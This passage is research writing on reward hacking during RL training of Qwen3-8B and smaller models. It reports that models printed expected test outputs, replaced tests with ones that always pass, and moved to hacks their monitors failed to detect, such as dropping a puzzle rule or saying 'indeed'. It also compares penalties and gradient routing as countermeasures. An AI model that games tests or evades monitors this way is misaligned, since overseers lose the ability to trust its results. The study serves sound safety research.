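Jiang and colleagues tested a wider range of penalties. They trained Qwen3-8B on competition programming problems with tests it could read but not edit, so it cheated mainly by printing the expected outputs. A monitor scored each attempt from 0 (honest) to 1 (cheating). The researchers multiplied this score by a fixed weight and subtracted the result from the reward, which was 1 for passing the visible tests and 0 for failing them.

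Strong penalties, with weights of 2 and 10, cut cheating from over 80 percent of passing solutions to 5 percent or less and raised honest passes from 5–8 percent of all attempts to 27–32 percent. Many of these honest programs still had faults. Only 16–17 percent of attempts were honest and passed a hidden set of tests, compared with 3–6 percent without a penalty. Increasing the weight from 2 to 10 made no consistent difference, which fits the earlier calculation that GRPO makes the exact size of a large penalty unimportant.

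The word "cheating" is debatable here, because the training prompt said that printing the expected outputs counted as success. When Jiang and colleagues removed that permission, the untrained model took such shortcuts in 0.9 percent of attempts, down from about 22 percent. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how penalties change a rewarded behavior than about how often models break rules.

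Weaker penalties had mixed results. In these runs, each training problem also had a version whose visible tests contained a wrong answer, so no honest solution could pass. The researchers compared two monitors. The code monitor (HACKTRACE) read the model's internal activity as it wrote its program, and the self-report monitor read that activity after the model was asked whether it had responded truthfully. The last two columns show cheating as a share of passing solutions on new problems with correct tests.

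| Monitor and weight | Passing cheat earns | Honest pass earns | Failure earns | Cheating, steps 20–120 | Cheating, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 81% | 95% |
| Self-report, 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.97 | −0.08 | 53% | 41% |
| Code, 1 | 0.11 | 0.99 | −0.05 | 30% | 1% |
| Self-report, 1 | 0.33 | 0.93 | −0.13 | 39% | 38% |

Where the visible tests were wrong, cheating was the best response in all four conditions, since an honest attempt could only fail. For the code monitor, a passing cheat would be worth less than an honest failure only if the weight exceeded roughly 1.2 to 1.4. The weights of 2 and 10 were well above this.

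Where the tests were correct, honest attempts could also pass. If about 30 percent of them did, as happened under the strong penalties, an honest attempt would earn about 0.19 to 0.26 on average. A cheat that always passed would earn more than this in every setting except the code monitor with a weight of 1. Cheating almost disappeared only in that setting, as the expected-reward condition predicts.

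It does less well at a weight of 0.5. A cheat kept more of its reward with the self-report monitor, so that condition should have had at least as much cheating, but it had much less. Jiang and colleagues have no explanation. They continued only five runs with each monitor, and cheating under the self-report monitor varied greatly between runs, but the difference was already clear in the first 120 steps, when there were 16 runs with each.

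A strong penalty can also fail if the monitor wrongly flags honest work. In one set of runs with a penalty weight of 10, the self-report monitor deducted an average of 1.99 from honest passing solutions late in the first 120 steps, more than the reward of 1 for passing honestly. As training continued, the model increasingly submitted nothing. By step 360, 90 percent of its attempts at new problems contained no program, and only 2 percent passed honestly, compared with 22 percent under the code monitor, which deducted only 0.05 from honest solutions.

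Neither set of runs had any cheating by then, so the cheating rate would not have distinguished them. Comparing only hacking with honest work also misses the difference, because submitting nothing can outcompete both. Jiang and colleagues largely solved the problem by refitting the self-report monitor on more complete labels, after which 26 percent of attempts still passed honestly late in training.

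### When the monitor misses one kind of hack

The penalty calculation treats all hacks as one response with one chance of detection, but a monitor may catch one kind every time and another kind never. Ward and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B and Countdown puzzles. Before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7 percent of attempts. It replaced the test with one that always passed in 2.0 percent of attempts, and removed the rule that it had to use each number once in 1.6 percent. The monitor detected every replaced test and no other hack.

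The monitor therefore caught about 43 percent of the hacks the model started with. If hacks always passed and honest attempts passed 60 percent of the time, the earlier formula would call for a penalty of about 0.94. But no penalty could discourage hacks that the monitor didn't detect. With a penalty in place, the model stopped replacing the test and instead removed the rule in about 26 percent of attempts, none of which the monitor detected. Penalties of other sizes gave similar results.

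A child who can no longer end a lesson by biting may start kicking for the same reason. To predict this, a clinician has to compare asking for a break with every other behavior that still gets one, not just with biting. For a model, we have to compare honest work with the undetected hack that earns the most reward.

The condition doesn't explain why the new hack stopped at about 26 percent of attempts. Removing the rule makes a puzzle easier, but the model still has to find an expression that reaches the target, so the hack may have little or no advantage on puzzles the model can solve honestly. The model may have hacked mostly on the puzzles it couldn't solve honestly, but this is a guess.

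Ward and colleagues found the same substitution in very simple tasks. In one, a small model earned 1 point for answering a question such as what color a banana is, and another 0.1 points for using "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". The monitor detected every word except "indeed". When detected words were penalized, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. The researchers chose tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail this way, so the results don't show how often it happens in practice. Training against a monitor may also teach a model to conceal its hacks.

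Their alternative, gradient routing, adds two sets of new parameters to the model and uses the monitor to choose which sets each attempt updates, instead of using it to change the reward. Flagged attempts update only one set, while other attempts update both. After training, the researchers delete the set that learned from the flagged attempts. They also train the set they keep on separate programming problems that offer no way to hack.

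Before the deletion, the model replaced the test in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterward it hardly hacked, and it solved roughly 16 percentage points more of the puzzles without a loophole than the starting model did. Undetected kinds of hack never became common, probably in part because replacing the test already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from another hack. Relative reinforcement would explain this, since one hack could keep the others rare just as a good alternative keeps problem behavior rare. When the researchers added the same parameters but let every attempt update both sets, the model still hacked in about 22 percent of attempts after the deletion.

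Because gradient routing leaves the reward unchanged, it can fail to teach a model the honest behavior. In one version of a number-sorting task, the small model could not distinguish the prompts that rewarded hacking, so it tried the hack on all of them. Training then had no honest answers to reward, and deleting the extra parameters could not make up for the missing practice. A penalty worked slightly better on this task because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.
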